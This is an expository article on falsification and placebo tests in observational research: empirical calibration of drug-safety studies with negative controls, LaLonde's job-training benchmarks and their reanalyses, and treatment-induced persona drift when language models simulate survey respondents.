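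They then replaced isoniazid and sertraline with drugs that had no known link to the outcome, according to product labels, a reference book on drug-induced disease and the published literature. The liver cohort study had enough data on 34 such drugs, and each bleeding study had enough on 46. At the 5% level, about two drugs in each study should have shown a statistically significant effect by chance. In fact, 17 of the 34 did in the liver study, and 33 of the 46 did in each bleeding study.

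### From a spread of errors to a p-value

Empirical calibration uses the null drugs to correct the p-value for the real one. It works with the natural logarithm of the relative risk, on which no effect is 0 and a doubling and a halving are equally far from it. As in any placebo test, the estimate for a null pair contains only sampling error, which the standard error already measures, and bias, which the network calls systematic error. The researcher assumes that the systematic errors follow a normal distribution, and finds the mean and standard deviation that make the observed estimates most probable. A null drug with few patients could be far from 0 by luck, so it has little influence on the fit. The result is the empirical null distribution, which describes the errors the design would make even with unlimited data. The researcher then compares the real estimate with it:

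calibrated z = (log estimate − mean error) ÷ √(SD of errors² + standard error²)

Suppose the errors on the null pairs have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the real study finds a relative risk of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale.

| | Ordinary | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from no effect | 0.405 | 0.405 − 0.1 = 0.305 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.224 |
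| z | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| p-value | 0.00005 | 0.17 |
| 95% interval for the relative risk | 1.23 to 1.82 | 0.88 to 2.10 |

A hundred times as many patients would raise the ordinary z to about 41 but the calibrated z only to 1.5, because a larger sample would not remove the bias. With this design, no relative risk between 0.75 and 1.64 can be significant after calibration, however large the study.

Ranking California among 38 placebo states followed similar reasoning, but the smallest p-value a rank can give there is 1/39. A fitted normal curve can give smaller p-values, which are accurate only if extreme errors are as rare as the curve implies.

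In the three studies from 2013, calibration left only the effect of isoniazid significant:

| | Mean error | SD of errors | Estimate for the real drug | Calibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid, cohort | −0.05 | 0.54 | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| Sertraline, case-control | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| Sertraline, self-controlled | 0.79 | 0.28 | 2.1 | 0.84 |

A mean error of 0.90 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.5, so sertraline looked slightly safer than the average drug that does not cause bleeding. The cohort design was right on average, but its errors varied so much that, even with unlimited data, the estimated odds ratio for a harmless drug could easily have been anywhere from 0.33 to 2.7. The estimate for isoniazid lies outside that range.

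Schuemie and colleagues tested the calibration by leaving out one null drug at a time, fitting the distribution to the rest and using it to calibrate the omitted drug's result. Two of the 34 null drugs in the cohort study were still significant after calibration, as were five and three of the 46 in the other two studies. These rates are close to the expected 5%, although five of 46 is somewhat high.

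### How many published findings would survive

Schuemie and colleagues also estimated how calibration would affect the wider literature. They used a text-mining program to search 31,386 papers from the previous ten years that used one of the three designs on healthcare data, and found 4,970 with an effect estimate in the abstract. Of these estimates, 82% were statistically significant before calibration and 38% after, so about 54% of the significant findings lost significance.

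They had no null pairs for these thousands of studies, so they had to assume a distribution of errors. The 54% figure assumes a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. With a mean of 0.25 and the same standard deviation, 33% of all estimates remained significant, and with both at 0.5, 14% did.

The paper describes 54% as a minimum, but this holds only if the errors in published studies are typically at least as large as its mildest assumption. The errors were larger than that in all three of the copied studies, but some later studies have measured much smaller errors. A finding that loses significance may also still be true. The calculation shows how many findings would lose significance under a plausible amount of bias, but doesn't measure the actual bias.

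### Synthetic positive controls

A p-value concerns only the case of no effect, so null pairs are enough to calibrate it. Calibrating a confidence interval also requires knowing the design's error when the drug does change the risk, for example by doubling it, and that error might be different. Real positive controls are hard to use for this because few exist for any given comparison, nobody knows the exact size of their effects, and doctors change how they prescribe a drug once they know its dangers.

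In *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (2018), Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues made outcomes with known effects by adding simulated cases to null outcomes. One null outcome was ingrowing toenails in people who took dabigatran or warfarin, two drugs that prevent blood clots. If the records show 100 cases among the dabigatran patients, adding 100 simulated cases doubles their risk, so the true relative risk becomes 2. The researchers made versions with relative risks of 1.5, 2 and 4.

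A statistical model predicts each patient's risk from the medical records, using for example sex and earlier fungal nail infections, and the simulated extra cases go mostly to patients with a high predicted risk. Assigning them at random would make the test too easy, because the extra cases would have no confounding. In a design that did not adjust for differences between patients, the estimates for true relative risks of 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 were 0.89, 1.33, 1.75 and 3.30.

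The researcher then lets the mean and spread of the errors change with the size of the true effect. The calibrated interval contains every true effect reasonably compatible with the estimate. Across four study designs, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value for 6% to 88% of the controls, depending on the design and effect size. After calibration, the range was 91% to 100%. Leaving out each null outcome, together with the positive controls made from it, still gave coverage close to 95%.

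Calibration can also help explain why studies disagree. One published comparison found less than half as much digestive bleeding with dabigatran as with warfarin, and another found 28% more. When Schuemie and colleagues repeated both on similar databases, calibration greatly widened the interval for the first, which had not adjusted for any differences between patients. It hardly changed the second, which had matched similar patients.

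Synthetic positive controls leave out some kinds of bias. If frail people get more ingrowing nails but the records do not show who is frail, the simulated cases will not be concentrated among frail patients as the real ones are. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that the controls may therefore contain too little unmeasured confounding, and that calibration may underestimate the error.

Another problem is that synthetic positive controls can miss bias caused by errors in the records. Suppose that 30 of every 100 recorded bleeds are coding errors. A drug that doubles the risk of real bleeding would add 70 cases, and the study would find a relative risk of 1.7. A synthetic positive control adds 100 cases and gives a relative risk of 2, so it does not reveal the underestimate. Researchers can skip positive controls and assume that the error is the same for every size of effect, as in the worked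 example above. But OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, a software guide, warns that the intervals will then miss the true effect too often if the method is biased towards finding no effect.

### Whether the real question has the same errors as the null pairs

Calibration requires the error on the real question to come from the same distribution as the errors on the null pairs, which is another form of exchangeability. Not every null pair has to share the confounding of the real question, although a single negative control would have to.

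Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016), simulated what happens when this assumption fails. In one simulation, the null drugs had an average odds ratio of 3, while the estimates for the drugs of interest were almost unbiased. A new drug that tripled the risk would then look exactly like a harmless one. They had new drugs in mind because doctors' prescribing habits change in the years after a drug's approval, so the errors in studies of older drugs may be a poor guide to the errors in studies of new ones.

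Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, replied that no sensible researcher would keep a design that gave an odds ratio of about 3 for every null drug. They also argued that real errors vary much more than the simulated ones. In an unadjusted comparison of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, the errors went in both directions and were so large that no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could have been significant after calibration. A distribution that wide probably includes the error on the real question, and if that error is smaller than most, calibration is only too cautious. Calibration also worked well in that comparison when tested by leaving out one null outcome at a time, although the outcomes ranged from ingrowing nails to obsessive-compulsive disorder. But they concede that they have no evidence of exchangeability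 beyond the null pairs.

Their reply is convincing when the errors on the null pairs are large. It is weaker when those errors are small, although they say a researcher can then be confident in the calibrated p-value. Suppose doctors give one of two painkillers mainly to patients who have had a stomach bleed, and the records do not include that earlier bleed. These patients are more likely to bleed again, but no more likely to get ingrown nails or hay fever. The null outcomes would show almost no error, so calibration would barely change a badly biased estimate for bleeding. Leaving out one null outcome at a time would not reveal the problem, because it affects none of them.

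*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, a simulation study, shows that the benefit of calibration depends heavily on the choice of controls. When the simulated data contained an unmeasured confounder, ordinary 95% intervals included the true effect only 31% of the time. Calibration raised this to 79% in one scenario with suitable null outcomes and 91% in another, but only to 36% with unsuitable ones. Even with dozens of controls, a researcher still needs to consider whether any of them could share the suspected bias.

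Researchers usually infer that a drug does not cause an outcome from a lack of evidence that it does, so some of the null pairs may have real effects. *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors*, a study of prostate cancer drugs, removed five events from its first list of nulls because the drugs' labels gave them as side effects. Mistakes like this make the error distribution look wider than it is, which makes real effects harder to detect. *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, 2025) allows for some invalid nulls by fitting a mixture of distributions instead of a single normal distribution. In simulations, the mixture detected real effects more often. But a cluster of high estimates could come from real effects or from a bias that some outcomes share, and researchers cannot tell which from the estimates alone.

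### Thresholds for seeing the result

Researchers in the network also use the null pairs to decide whether to reveal a study's main result. OHDSI's *SOS challenge study diagnostics* (2023) sets out a sequence of checks on the database, the definitions of the patient groups and the study design. If a study fails at any stage, it stops and its result stays hidden. Fixing the thresholds in advance prevents researchers from excusing a failed check because they like the result.

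Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, summarise the empirical null distribution by its expected absolute systematic error, the average size of the error on the log scale, ignoring direction. They suggest a limit of 0.25. At that limit, if the errors average zero, systematic error alone could make a harmless drug appear to have a relative risk anywhere from 0.54 to 1.85.

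They tried this limit and several others on 11,716 analyses of blood-pressure drugs and outcomes that the drugs should not affect. One of the others, balance, limited how much the two groups of patients could differ in each recorded characteristic. Another, equipoise, required at least half of the patients to be people who might plausibly have received either drug.

| Threshold | Analyses that passed | Average error among them | Intervals that wrongly excluded 1 |
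|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.38 | 15.2% |
| Systematic error below 0.25 | 82.9% | 0.35 | 14.3% |
| Balance | 42.0% | 0.28 | 11.0% |
| Equipoise | 23.8% | 0.02 | 4.7% |
| All thresholds | 13.9% | 0.00 | 3.9% |

The limit on systematic error helped surprisingly little. Conover and colleagues applied it using one set of null outcomes and measured the remaining error on a broader set. The analyses that passed had an average error of 0.35 on the broader set, though it should have been below 0.25 if the two sets had the same distribution of errors.

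One possible reason is that they chose the second set on less evidence, so some of its outcomes may not be true nulls. The near-zero error under the equipoise threshold suggests that most were true nulls, although the drugs in those comparisons may have been more alike. Either way, the result gives some reason to doubt that a design's errors on one list of nulls predict its errors on another, let alone on the real question.

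Strict thresholds also leave many questions unanswered. Only 11.5% of the 471,321 analyses in the full blood-pressure study would have passed them all. In *The necessity of validity diagnostics when drawing causal inferences from observational data*, Weaver, Voss and colleagues (2024) ran 80 analyses of whether Remicade, a drug for autoimmune diseases, causes an inflammation of the eye, and 24% passed. Even the analyses that passed could be uninformative; for patients with rheumatoid arthritis, the 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.14 to 10.47.

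By 2026 Johnson & Johnson was routinely using such thresholds to investigate possible side effects. Haynes, Reps and colleagues (2026), in *Active Safety Surveillance Using Real‐World Evidence (ASSURE) Implementation*, report on the programme's first 19 months, when the company's researchers attempted 110 evaluations. Ten stopped because the data were too thin or could not identify the outcome, and 26 more stopped at the checks on study design. The number that passed is given as 74 in the abstract and 68 in the main text. The programme required only 20% of patients to be in equipoise, compared with the 50% that had worked well for Conover and colleagues. A threshold of 10% had left an average error of 0.33 in the blood-pressure study, so an evaluation that passed at 20% could still contain substantial bias.

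### A measured error or a pass mark

The design in the worked example has an average error of about 0.18, so it would pass the limit of 0.25. Yet accounting for its errors raises a p-value from 0.00005 to 0.17. A design that only just passed, with errors centred on zero, would do worse. If its standard error were 0.1, ordinary tests would find an effect for about 55% of harmless drugs. A reader who knows only that a study passed can't tell whether to trust its ordinary p-value, but the fitted distribution shows how much to adjust it.

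A large study can also fail a standard placebo test when its bias is small. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* compared people with and without a record of stress, and used 22 null outcomes. Ten of them were significant even at a threshold of 0.00625, which would discredit the study if the test were simply pass or fail. But the average error was only 0.062, or about 6% in either direction. After calibration, none of the associations with the null outcomes or the eight skin diseases was significant. The design was too biased to detect a slight increase in risk, but it could still have detected a large one.

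Calibration makes it harder to detect real harm, which matters especially when a drug company is checking whether its medicine is safe. The prostate cancer study therefore tested its calibration on 12 known side effects, and reported the smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting for each drug and event. In the worked example, that effect would be a relative risk of about 1.9, so a drug that raised the risk by 50% would be missed more often than not.

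## Job-training data where the experimental answer is known

Some job-training programmes chose their trainees at random, so economists have experimental estimates of their effects. They can run a falsification test on non-experimental estimates of the same effects and see whether the estimates that pass are closer to the experimental results. A researcher who calibrates her design on null drugs can't make this comparison for the drug she is studying, because she doesn't know its true effect.

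### LaLonde's exercise

In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work Demonstration gave Americans with very poor job prospects a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. Participants included women on welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. The organisation running it randomly assigned qualified applicants to a job or to a control group that got nothing. Women in the programme earned $851 more in 1979 than women in the control group, and men earned $886 more in 1978. These benchmarks are uncertain, with standard errors of $307 and $476.

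In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) examined what an economist would have found without the experiment's control group. He replaced that group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). He also made smaller comparison groups from each survey by keeping only people who resembled the trainees, such as women on welfare. He then estimated the programme's effect on earnings with the usual methods of the time. Some compared earnings after the programme, with or without adjustment for age, schooling and race. Others used versions of difference-in-differences or adjusted for earnings before the programme.

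The estimates ran from −$3,363 to $3,578 for women and from −$15,578 to $1,714 for men. Models that also predict who joins the programme gave narrower ranges, from $439 to $1,747 for women and from −$1,333 to $213 for men.

LaLonde also ran what economists would now call a placebo test, using earnings in 1975, before the training began, as the outcome. The table shows the results for nine of his 14 comparison groups, adjusted for age, schooling and race.

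| Comparison group | Gap in 1975 earnings | Estimated effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, PSID | −$4,882 | −$2,143 | −$2,994 |
| Women, PSID, on welfare | −$1,515 | $870 | +$19 |
| Women, PSID, on welfare and not working | −$100 | $2,915 | +$2,064 |
| Women, CPS | −$5,813 | −$2,650 | −$3,501 |
| Women, CPS, on welfare and not working | −$780 | $756 | −$95 |
| Men, PSID | −$7,624 | −$8,067 | −$8,953 |
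| Men, PSID, not working | $455 | −$509 | −$1,395 |
| Men, CPS | −$4,654 | −$4,416 | −$5,302 |
| Men, CPS, poor and unemployed | $878 | $224 | −$662 |

The most accurate estimate in the table, $870, failed the test badly. LaLonde remarks that few economists would have reported it, because the same method showed a $1,500 gap between the groups before the programme and so had evidently not made them comparable. The comparison group with the smallest gap in 1975 gave an estimate more than three times the true effect.

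### Why matching earnings in 1975 was not enough

The experimental control group shows what the trainees would have earned without the programme, so it can explain both results. These are average earnings for the women:

| | 1975 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental control group | $877 | $3,819 |
| PSID, on welfare | $2,327 | $3,569 |
| PSID, on welfare and not working | $937 | $1,602 |

The women in the control group earned far more in 1979 than in 1975 although they had no training. Applicants had to be unemployed and have worked little in the previous six months, so the programme recruited many of them at a low point. The PSID women who were on welfare and not working had the same 1975 earnings as the control group, but their average age was about 41, compared with about 33 for the applicants, and their earnings recovered much less. A researcher who used these women as the counterfactual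 would credit the programme with a recovery that would have happened without training.

The larger PSID welfare group started well ahead of the trainees, but the trainees would have caught up by 1979 without any help. The estimate was accurate because the gap in 1975 and the later recovery happened to cancel.

The test missed the $2,064 error because the bias came from what happened after 1975, not because the test lacked power. The factory closure in the minimum-wage example caused the same problem. The 1975 gap was −$100 with a standard error of $208, which rules out a gap near $2,000 in that year. For the men who were not working, the test was also imprecise, with a gap of $455 and a standard error of $704.

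A strict pass mark fails to pick out the accurate estimates in these data. Suppose a comparison group passes if its 1975 gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and its estimate is accurate if it lies within $1,000 of the benchmark. Only two of the 14 comparison groups pass, and neither gives an accurate estimate. Three of the 12 that fail give accurate estimates.

The size of the gap is much more informative. The correlation between the 1975 gap and the error is 0.97 across the eight groups of women and 0.99 across the six groups of men. These figures overstate how well the test works, because the groups overlap and the largest gaps belong to groups that no careful researcher would use. But a researcher who chose a group with a smaller gap would usually have avoided the worst errors.

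Even so, an estimate can be wrong when the gap is zero. At that point, a straight line fitted to the women's results puts the estimate about $1,300 too high. The men's line puts it about $1,300 too low, partly because the poor and unemployed men in the surveys recovered faster than the trainees would have. Calculating either error requires the experimental results.

### Discarding the estimators that fail

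LaLonde concluded that non-experimental evaluations of training programmes could contain large and unknown biases. James Heckman and his colleagues thought this too pessimistic, arguing that no competent economist would take all of LaLonde's estimates seriously. *Do We Need Experimental Data to Evaluate the Impact of Manpower Training on Earnings?* (Heckman, Hotz and Dabos, 1987) tested the competing estimators on data for young school dropouts and adult women. The tests rejected some estimators, and the remaining ones led to the same inference about the programme as the experiment did. *Choosing Among Alternative Nonexperimental Methods For Estimating The Impact* (Heckman and Hotz, 1989) reanalysed the programme's data and reported that a simple testing procedure eliminated the estimators that disagreed with the experiment.

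Requiring an estimate to support the same inference as the experiment is a looser standard than requiring a small error in dollars. LaLonde's estimate of $2,915 for women and the experimental estimate of $851 are both positive and significant, but a government could reach opposite conclusions from them about whether the programme was worth its cost. The experimental results were also public by then, so the two papers could not show that a researcher who did not know the answer would have chosen the same tests.

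Later economists mostly did not adopt the procedure. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, explain that it could rule out particularly poor estimators but gave no clear way to choose among the many that fit the earlier data reasonably well and relied on different assumptions. LaLonde had only one calendar year of earnings from before the programme, and he had already acknowledged that tests with more years might have guided researchers to better estimates.

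*Nonexperimental Versus Experimental Estimates of Earnings Impacts* (Glazerman, Levy and Myers, 2003) provides the best evidence on how close estimators that pass falsification tests come to the experimental answer. It covers 1,150 comparisons from 12 studies of training, welfare and employment services. Some of the studies had tested their estimators, typically by applying them to outcomes from before the programme. Estimators that failed the tests missed the experimental effect on annual earnings by nearly $2,900 on average, while those that passed still missed it by more than $1,000.

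Passing therefore predicted an error smaller by a factor of almost three, but the error was often still too large to settle the policy question. Glazerman and colleagues give the example of Job Corps, a training programme that cost about $16,500 per trainee. An evaluation found that an earnings gain of about $1,200 a year justified the cost, but an estimate $800 lower would have reversed that conclusion. Part of the remaining error comes from chance variation in both the experiments and the estimates being tested, so the average bias of the recommended estimators is probably smaller than their average error.

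The source of the comparison group was nearly as informative about the error as the test was. The average error was under $900 when the comparison group came from the same labour market as the trainees, and over $2,000 when it came from a national dataset. The source and the test result may overlap as evidence, because a local comparison group is also more likely to pass the test.

### Modern methods on the same data

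In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reanalysed LaLonde's data using matching methods, which compare each trainee with survey respondents who had a similar estimated probability of being in the programme. Their estimates were close to the experimental result. They had used only men whose earnings in 1974 were known, 62% of LaLonde's male trainees. These men had been out of work for longer, and the experimental effect for them was $1,794, twice the figure for the original sample. Smith and Todd then found, in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, that the matching estimates depended heavily on which men and which variables the researcher included.

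Imbens and Xu applied ten methods to Dehejia and Wahba's sample, including several that use machine learning. All but the simple difference in means adjusted for the same ten characteristics, including earnings in 1974 and 1975. With the CPS as the comparison group, the simple difference was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were close to the experimental estimate of $1,794. Imbens and Xu then dropped people who had no good counterpart in the other group. The experimental effect for the remaining trainees was $1,911, and all the estimates clustered around it.

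With the PSID, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before this trimming. Afterwards they were closer together, but all were negative, while the experimental effect for the trimmed sample was $306. The standard errors are large enough that chance could explain this gap. In LaLonde's original male sample, which lacks earnings for 1974, the modern estimates fell within a fairly narrow range, but most were negative, while the experimental effect was $886.

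Methods can agree and still be wrong because they all adjust for the same characteristics. The programme recruited former offenders and drug addicts, but the ten characteristics include neither a criminal record nor a history of addiction. Suppose that survey respondents who match the trainees on all ten earn $2,000 more than the trainees would have earned without the programme, because fewer of the respondents have a record. Every method that adjusts well for the ten will then use a counterfactual that is $2,000 too high, so its estimate will be $2,000 too low. Agreement between the methods is evidence that they have adjusted properly for what the surveys recorded, but not that they have accounted for other differences. LaLonde's data include an example of methods agreeing on a wrong answer. Seven methods gave estimates between $2,915 and $3,145 when the comparison group was the PSID women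 who were on welfare and not working.

A method can also get the average effect right while misestimating the effects for different kinds of trainees. In the untrimmed CPS data, one machine-learning method nearly reproduced the experimental average, but its estimates for different kinds of trainees ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the experimental estimates ranged only from −$236 to $3,817. More than a quarter of the trainees appeared, by its estimates, to have lost money from the programme. After trimming, the two sets of estimates roughly agreed.

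### What the failed placebo test meant

For their placebo test, Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975 as the outcome and adjusted for the other characteristics, including earnings in 1974. The experimental data passed this test. With both the CPS and the PSID, every non-experimental method found a large negative effect that was significantly different from zero, even after trimming. The test therefore did not distinguish the CPS estimates, which were accurate, from the PSID estimates, some of which were not.

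The placebo test may have failed because trainees and survey respondents differ in some unmeasured way, such as perseverance, which would bias the main estimate too. Or it may have failed because earnings and employment in 1975 are themselves the important confounders. The main analysis adjusts for them, but the placebo test can't, because 1975 earnings are its outcome. In that case the test would reject a sound method, contrary to one of the assumptions that Eggers and colleagues set out.

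In LaLonde's results with the CPS women, adding 1975 earnings to the adjustment moved the estimate from −$2,650 to $1,127, within $300 of the benchmark. With the CPS men, it moved the estimate from −$4,416 to −$1,102, still about $2,000 too low. The placebo test failed in both cases, and a researcher without the experiment could not have told which of the two new estimates to believe.

More years of earlier data would help, because a researcher could run a placebo test on one year while adjusting for several others. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that records six years of earnings before the win, and the data easily passed their placebo tests. The lottery itself supplied much of the randomness, but there is no separate experiment to check the estimates against.

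Imbens and Xu regard the result from combining Dehejia and Wahba's sample with CPS data as an outlier, and suggest it may have given researchers false confidence. Most methodological papers on these data use that combination, so a new method that reproduces the experimental estimate of $1,794 has succeeded on an unusually favourable case.

### The four combinations of test result and accuracy

Job-training research contains an example of every combination:

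| | Accurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Heckman, Hotz and Dabos: surviving estimators led to the same inference as the experiment | LaLonde: women on welfare and not working, 1975 gap of −$100, error of +$2,064 |
| Failed | Imbens and Xu: CPS comparison group, large placebo effect, estimates near the true $1,794 | LaLonde: PSID men, 1975 gap of −$7,624, error of −$8,953 |

The evidence for a pass with an accurate estimate is the least precise of the four, because it concerns the inference and not the size of the error. *Matching As An Econometric Evaluation Estimator* (Heckman, Ichimura and Todd, 1997) provides a second example, using a job-training programme and comparison groups from the same labour markets. The study rejected the assumptions behind ordinary matching, which left a bias equal to a considerable fraction of the programme's effect. Matching combined with difference-in-differences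 passed the study's tests and was effective at removing the bias. These tests examined each method's assumptions in general, a broader category than placebo tests on earlier earnings.

A falsification test can fail even though the estimate is accurate, for two reasons. The accuracy may be a coincidence, as it was for LaLonde's $870, and a researcher who used the same comparison group for another programme should not expect similar accuracy. Or the main analysis may have adjusted for a confounder that the placebo test had to leave out, which may be why the CPS estimates are accurate. In Imbens and Xu's analysis of the women using the PSID, many modern estimates were also close to the experimental result, though often imprecise, but a placebo test on the number of children the women had in 1975 failed.

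### Choosing a method by its placebo error

If placebo errors predicted real errors, a researcher could run several methods on a fake treatment and keep the one whose estimate was closest to zero. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński tested whether they do, using the job-training data, in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (2018). They took survey respondents who had received no training and labelled some as trainees, favouring those whose recorded characteristics resembled the real trainees'. They then ranked seven methods by their errors on this fake training and compared the ranking with the methods' errors against the known effect of the real programme.

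They tested the placebo ranking in three settings. The first used the experimental effect of $1,794 as the truth. The second treated the experiment's own control group as if it had been trained, so the true effect was exactly zero. For the third, they built an artificial population with no unmeasured confounders. When they judged methods by their bias, the placebo ranking did no better than picking a method at random, and often did worse. In two of the three settings, it was negatively correlated with the true ranking. A second procedure, which simulated entire datasets, had the same problem. In one setting, the methods the two procedures chose were 30 to 37 times worse than the best one.

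A placebo exercise can favour the wrong method partly because the fake trainees come from the untreated group. Suppose that an extra year of schooling raises earnings more for people who have been through the programme. A method that assumes the same return to schooling for everyone will be biased on the real data, but not on the fake data, where nobody has been through the programme. In a simulation with a flaw of this kind, the placebo exercise picked the better of two methods only 2.3% of the time. The exercise can't detect unmeasured confounding either, since only recorded characteristics determine who becomes a fake trainee. Similarly, tests that assign fake laws to states at random can't detect bias that arises from which states choose to act.

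The placebo ranking was more useful for total error, which combines bias and chance, because most of that error here was due to chance. But resampling the original data, a simpler way to measure chance error, did at least as well. Advani and colleagues advise researchers to run several methods and look at the range of estimates. This is a sensible check on the choice of method, but a narrow range can still be far from the truth, as with the women's estimates of around $3,000.

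### Few comparisons in other fields

Researchers in other fields have compared many non-experimental estimates with experiments, but they rarely record whether each estimate had passed a falsification test. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed medical studies that use patient records to imitate a particular randomised trial. Across 106 pairs of studies and trials, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.58, and 84 pairs (79%) agreed, meaning that the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Among the 62 pairs in which the study closely followed the trial's design, the correlation was 0.83 and 54 (87%) agreed, compared with 30 (68%) of the other 44.

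An imprecise study agrees with its trial more easily on this measure, just as it passes an ordinary placebo test more easily. Wang and colleagues looked for predictors of agreement among 21 features of the studies, such as the type of database and how well the outcome matched the trial's, but they did not include negative control results. Their figures are evidence that a design closer to the trial's predicts a more accurate answer, but not that passing a falsification test predicts one.

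*Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) also compares observational estimates with experimental ones by study design. It treats an error of up to 0.10 standard deviations as tolerable, which in education would move a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The closest medical evidence on falsification tests is the blood-pressure study by Conover and colleagues, which had no experiment for comparison. For now, most of the evidence on whether passing a test predicts an accurate estimate comes from job training, and much of that comes from one 1970s programme.

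## Language models standing in for people in experiments

Applicants to the 1970s job-training programme either got a job or did not, so economists saw only one of the two possible outcomes for each person. A researcher who replaces people with a language model seems to escape this limit, because she can write a short description of a person, called a persona, and give each treatment to a separate copy of it.

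Suppose she wants to know whether a statement about border security changes how people rank illegal immigration as a problem for the government. She tells the model to answer as a 30-year-old man, shows it the statement, asks the question and records the answer. Then she starts a new conversation with the same persona and a different statement. Models answer partly at random, so she repeats both conversations many times, and does the same with other personas. Her estimate is the difference between the two arms:

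estimate = average answer after statement A − average answer after statement B

In an experiment on people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. When a language model stands in for people, the two copies of a persona match word for word, so there seem to be no differences left to balance. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, call this a within-persona counterfactual design. Firms already sell access to simulated respondents, and social scientists use them to try out experiments before paying for human participants.

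In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had 119,330 human participants in total. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, but they were systematically too large.

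### How the treatment changes the person

The current price of a product can't affect what a shopper paid for it in the past. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) told GPT-4o-mini the current price of a grocery product and asked it to fill in what the customer had paid last time. They repeated this for 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the normal one. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher price for the last purchase. It also gave higher prices for competing products and a longer time until the product expired.

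These are sensible guesses about real shops, where expensive products tend to be sold beside other expensive products. But they put the simulated customers at the two prices in different situations. When Gui and Toubia asked whether the simulated customer would buy, the share who would first rose with the price and then fell. Among about 1,000 people who answered similar questions, the share fell as the price rose.

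Lin and colleagues explain why this can happen with any treatment. A persona that gives only age and sex leaves nearly everything else about the person open, and the model fills in the rest from the whole conversation, including the treatment. The simulated person can therefore change with the treatment, which they call user drift. In their example, a test compares two health coaches, one of which talks about exercise in technical terms. The model may simulate a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active person with the other. If the less technical coach gets higher ratings, it may be more helpful, or its simulated client may be easier to please.

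A real person's politics exist before she reads a statement about immigration. In the simulation the statement comes first, and the model settles the politics afterwards. The two arms can then differ in the way that vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in health, even though the researcher assigned the treatment herself. Here is an invented example, in which neither statement changes anyone's mind:

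| | After a statement on border security | After a statement on immigrants' work |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people who are Republicans | 60% | 45% |
| Simulated people who are Democrats | 40% | 55% |
| Republicans who answer "high priority" | 80% | 80% |
| Democrats who answer "high priority" | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone who answers "high priority" | 60% | 52.5% |

The researcher would report an effect of 7.5 percentage points. All of it is bias.

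### Race and party as negative controls

A researcher can look for drift in the simulated people by asking them about traits that the treatment should not change. Lin and colleagues use race, citizenship, political party and ideology as negative control outcomes, and ask each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that an answer about party cannot influence the answer about immigration. If answers about race differ between the two arms, the arms contain different simulated people.

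To measure the difference, they use the total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between the arms for every possible answer and halves the total:

distance = ½ × sum of |share in arm A − share in arm B|

For the party shares in the table:

distance = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15

15% of the simulated people in one arm would have to change party for the arms to match. A distance of 0 means the arms are identical, and 1 means they have no answers in common.

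The size of the bias depends on both the distance and how much the groups differ on the outcome. In the example, a distance of 0.15 produced a bias of 0.075 because Republicans and Democrats were 50 points apart on immigration. If they had agreed, the same drift would have caused no bias.

Lin and colleagues point out that chance also pushes the measured distance above zero. If a persona names each party half the time in both arms, there is no drift, but the measured distance will still average about 0.10 with 30 trials per arm and about 0.25 with five. Averaging over many personas does not remove this error, because a distance is never negative. Kutzner and colleagues say that before interpreting any difference between treatments, researchers need to know how much two copies of a persona differ under the same treatment. That comparison is a placebo test, and it would show how much of a distance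 of 0.15 is noise.

Lin and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, the model read a statement about either border security or immigrants' contribution to the economy, then said how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other two, it talked to an AI agent that recommended a book or a film. The researchers had told the agent to be positive or negative about the title, and afterwards asked how likely the simulated user was to read or watch it.

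They tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and Google's Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. For most models they used 100 personas, each with the age and sex of a real survey respondent or reviewer, and ran 30 trials of each treatment per persona. For Gemini they used only ten personas and five trials, so its results are much noisier.

They found substantial distances across models and experiments. In the immigration survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but Gemma 3, the smallest, drifted much more. In the film experiment, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS hardly drifted at all. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two models are worse at working out what sort of person would have the conversation. The two models were also the worst at recalling their own persona after the conversation in a separate check on the book experiment. If that explanation is right, more capable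 models may drift more, because they are better at inventing a person who fits the treatment.

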